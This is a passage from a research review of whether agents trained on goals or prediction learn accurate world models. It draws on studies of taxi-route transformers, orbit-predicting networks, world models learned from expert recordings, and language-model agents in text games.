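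Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. They point out that standard reinforcement learning teaches an agent which actions earn rewards but little about what those actions do. Their method keeps the same goals and attempts, and also trains the agent to predict the observation that follows some of its actions. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, this raised a small model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9%. A larger model with a stronger training method improved only from 90.8% to 91.8%.

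The improvement suggests that the goals alone had not taught the smaller agent everything useful about its environment, but it doesn't show that the agents learned the odds. Lu and colleagues chose a loss that gives less weight to unlikely words, because observations often contain random details such as product codes. When an event has two possible outcomes, this loss pushes the prediction towards the likelier one until the model's confidence reaches a fixed cut-off. A model trained this way on the repair logs would learn that repairs usually fail, but its confidence would settle near the cut-off whether the true failure rate was 70% or 90%. The training still made the agents more successful, which fits the view that such tasks depend more on what usually happens than on exact probabilities.

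### Offering the bets to a language-model agent

No one appears to have published an experiment that offers probe goals to a language-model agent in an environment with known probabilities. Khetarpal and colleagues come closest in subject, using a language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task. When a planner considered only the actions that the model judged possible, it found a rewarding arrangement of three blocks after an average of 2.75 simulated searches. When it considered every action, it found none in four searches. But they asked the model for its predictions directly instead of inferring them from its choices, and the instruction was always to move the blocks close together.

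Researchers could also compare narrow and wide training goals here, as suggested for agents that follow temporal logic, using a simulated tool that fails at random with a known probability. To separate the effect of goals from that of prediction, they would start every agent from the same pretrained model and let each use the tool equally often in training. They would also offer the bets to the original model to see how much it had already learned from text.

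They would also have to keep records of the tool's past calls out of the prompt. If the prompt said that 30 of the last 100 calls had succeeded, an agent could bet well by calculating the success rate from that record. Its choices would reveal the 30%, but the number would have come from the prompt rather than from anything the agent learned while pursuing its goals.

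## Tests of what systems trained on many tasks know of their environments

Without probe goals, researchers can still test what a trained system knows by forcing it off its usual path, reading its internal activity, giving it new goals or asking it to predict what will happen. Most of these tests check which state follows an action, not how often it does, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a system knows the odds of an uncertain event. The tests can show whether training on narrow goals leaves gaps in what a system knows.

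### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known test is by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. The trained model is a goal-conditioned policy whose only kind of goal is to reach a given destination. The map is deterministic and has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

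One model learned from shortest routes. A second learned from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths. A third learned from random walks, with the end of each walk labelled as its destination, much as in hindsight relabelling. All three almost always chose legal turns, and 97% of the first model's routes for new trips were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models behaved as if they had a consistent map. The compression test checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The distinction test used routes that led to different places, and checked whether the model recognised continuations that were legal from only one of those places. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked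 lowest.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression (best is 1) | Distinction, recall (best is 1) | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | at least 99% |

When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, 66% of the first model's routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 68% of routes that long would contain no detour, so the model must have failed on almost every route that had one. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the chance of a detour was 75%.

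The random-walk model was also larger than the first model and had 39 times as much training data. But the second model, which was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the first, did no better than the first. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than the amount of data. The routes varied in behaviour but not in goals, since every training example had the same kind of goal. The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games coped with forced moves but one trained on championship games did not.

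Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, made a related comparison between networks of equal size. They generated a million small grids of 16 cells with random names. One network learned to predict the steps of random walks. Another saw a walk that visited every cell once, then had to give the shortest path between two cells. On grids of 25 cells, the first predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly. The second was perfect at its own task, but on the larger grids it solved 3.6% of trips from one edge to the opposite edge. These trips require four moves in a straight line, one more than fits in a 16-cell grid. Further training with random walks as the context raised this to 78%.

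The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a whole path is harder to get right than a single step, but the networks' internal activity also differed. The first network converted the walk into coordinates and then no longer needed the list of directions, while the second relied on that list throughout. The first network had no goals, so its map is another example of something learned from prediction alone.

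### A good map, badly used

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion.

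The researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the model used this information, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was right for the false position in at least one trial. The connections between intersections were somewhat less clear. When they supplied an intersection and a turn, the correct next intersection had the strongest response for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

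The model made illegal turns mainly because its internal signal for the current intersection weakened. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when one signal weakens, another can take over. This happened most often late in a ride when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange drawing. Confusing two places had little to do with the model's failures on the compression test. It failed on 94 of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, although it had correctly identified the shared intersection in all 146.

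A test of behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a wrong map from a good map that the model uses badly. But the random-walk model had the most varied training of the three, so its good map is no evidence that the models that failed after one detour also had good maps.

### What a failed test implies about the goals

The shortest-route model is a competent agent without a coherent world model, but it isn't a counterexample to Theorem 1 because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It isn't given its current position and has to infer it from its past turns. It accepts only a single destination, so it can't attempt most of the sequences that the theorem includes. Its 97% is also an average, whereas the theorem assumes a limit on the worst failure.

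The theorem implies that an agent whose policy gives badly wrong transition probabilities must do badly on some goal in the family, but not necessarily on one that anyone tested. If an agent does very well on the tested tasks but behaves incoherently elsewhere, those tasks didn't require coherence. For example, a printed table of the shortest route for each of the 21 million ordered pairs of intersections would be perfect at the taxi task. But a driver forced off the route would be lost, because the table lists turns but not where they lead.

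Yet an observer could recover nearly the whole map from this table. If the answer for a trip between two intersections is a single turn, there must be a street between them. The observer would miss only streets that aren't the shortest way between their own two ends, which no shortest route uses. In a world without chance, shortest-route goals can therefore be varied enough for an observer to recover this much of the map, if the agent is perfect at all of them. An agent that fails after detours can't use the map off its routes, but its policy may still contain one.

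Incoherence shows that narrow goals allowed the gap, not that they caused it. To identify the cause, researchers have to change the training and nothing else, and the Manhattan comparison does this only roughly.

### Planets without gravity

A network's design can also produce gaps. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers.

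Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A search for a formula that fit the transformer's answers produced a different, meaningless result in each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had been given each planet's mass, velocity and position.

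The system failed by a stricter standard than the theorems use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether the system's knowledge carried over to a new question. In the theorems' narrow sense, a system that predicts the next position almost perfectly has an excellent world model, even if it has learned nothing about force.

In the study's Othello experiments, the researchers took a network that could already predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Predicting a legal move doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves. This fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that an agent's goals never test. The random-walk taxi model showed the same tendency more weakly, with similar internal patterns for intersections that allowed the same turns.

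*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports different results on a simplified version of the orbit task after changes to the network. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with no indication of which codes were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse, while one given only the last two encoded the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. Both were trained on the same task, so a network's failure to encode a law doesn't always mean that its training data were too narrow. The network given 100 positions predicted more accurately, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favoured the one with the poorer encoding of force.

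### New goals for models trained on experts

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a world model learned from one goal can serve another. They studied explicit world models, which are networks trained to predict what follows an action, rather than models that an observer recovers from a policy. The networks learned from recordings of experts pursuing a single goal, and a separate planner then used them to pursue new goals.

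Recordings of experts give little evidence about the effects of other actions, because an expert tends to do the same thing whenever the same situation arises. Suppose the maintenance robot's logs always show it repairing the open machine, and 80% of the repairs work. A model that predicted an 80% chance of the machine running, whatever the action, would fit the logs perfectly but would wrongly predict that walking away usually gets the machine running. Nam and colleagues found signs of this in trained models, where changing the action altered predictions less in situations where the experts' behaviour was most uniform.

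To make the test fair, the researchers chose new tasks with familiar values for variables such as the agent's position, the block's position and the action, though the combinations could be unfamiliar. For each variable taken separately, at least 95% of the new values had to lie where the training data were reasonably dense. In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, so it moves towards the block whenever it is far away. In one new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block.

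Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images and three that receive the true positions. The table gives the average success rate, first for the image-based models and then for the others.

| Training task | Same task | New goal, no contact with objects | New goals, contact with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 91 / 100 | 83 / 100 | – |
| Push a T-shaped block | 58 / 91 | 25 / 100 | 28 / 64 and 34 / 79 |
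| Insert a peg | 40 / 72 | 49 / 87 | 14 / 20 |
| Move a cube | 41 / 25 | 45 / 77 | 35 / 16 |

Models given true positions did at least as well on new goals without contact as on the original tasks, but they did worse on every new goal that involved moving objects. The averages for the image models combine very different results. On Avoid-T, one model fell from 85% to 27%, while another stayed at 85%.

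Some of the new goals may be harder to plan for, even with a perfect model. But prediction errors, which don't depend on the planner, also rose. For one of the models with true positions, the error over five steps was 476 times larger when the block had to be stacked on the target than in the original task, although the original error was tiny.

Nam and colleagues argue that training need not cover every combination of feature values. Suppose a world has ten features with two possible values each, making 1,024 states. If the next value of each feature depends on only two features and the action, there are four cases to learn per feature, or 40 in total, for each action. The recordings could miss most of the states and still cover all 40. They present this coverage as sufficient if the model has also learned which features matter and can detect whether it is in contact with an object. They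 don't claim that expert recordings are enough to teach it these things.

The same structure would help an observer who used probe goals, but only if the observer knew about it beforehand. If thousands of transitions depended on a few shared probabilities, the observer would need bets only on those probabilities.

### Language-model agents that predict badly

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents' task success with their knowledge of the environment. They gave the agents tasks in 30 text-based games, choosing tasks that together covered all the reachable rooms and objects. They then quizzed the agents on details such as where things were, which rooms connected and which key fitted which lock.

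GPT-5.1, a leading model of late 2025, completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. The agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying something, such as whether a box was locked. Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finishing a task in few steps, which discourages exploration.

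Comparing the two models requires some caution because the scoring marks a question as unanswerable if the agent had no opportunity to learn the fact. An agent that completes fewer tasks may face more such questions, which may be easier to get right. The quiz also tests what an agent picks up during a few games rather than what it learned in training.

A second approach is to train agents to predict how their environments respond and test whether they then act better. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, cautions that accurate prediction and success at tasks are not interchangeable, and that accuracy over one step can collapse over several. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), however, reports that both improved in a model after reinforcement learning on predicting environment responses. The model's stated predictions in command-line tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%, and the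 paper presents the results as direct evidence that better prediction caused the improvement in task performance.

But the training could have helped in other ways. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the reward. They trained a small language model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld's household tasks. In one version, the reward depended on how closely the prediction matched the actual next observation. In a second, the prediction was compared with a real observation from an unrelated moment. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward.

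| Reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Steps spent repeating a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% | 25% |
| True next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% | 3% |
| Unrelated observation | 27% | 35% | 83% | 2% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% | 2% |

The agent trained to predict wrong observations was almost as successful as the one trained to predict the right ones. All the trained agents spent far less time stuck in loops and considered alternative actions more often, which may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers stopped supplying a list of permitted actions, the agent trained on true observations was the least successful of the three, with a success rate of 9% in one attempt, against about 14% for the others. These results make it harder to know how much of the gain that Lu and colleagues found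 in ALFWorld came from better knowledge of the environment.

The experiment shows that agents can become much better at these tasks while their predictions get worse. It doesn't show that a nearly perfect agent could succeed without accurate expectations, since even the best agent failed in most single attempts. The measure of knowledge is also questionable, because rewarding an agent for stating false predictions may change what it says without changing the expectations it acts on. Theorem 1 is about choices, so offering both agents the same bets would test it more directly.

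An agent benefits from accurate predictions only if it consults them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports on agents that could query a separate world model before acting. Most agents rarely used it, and access to it did not reliably raise their success. Agents built on Llama models queried it most often but benefited little.
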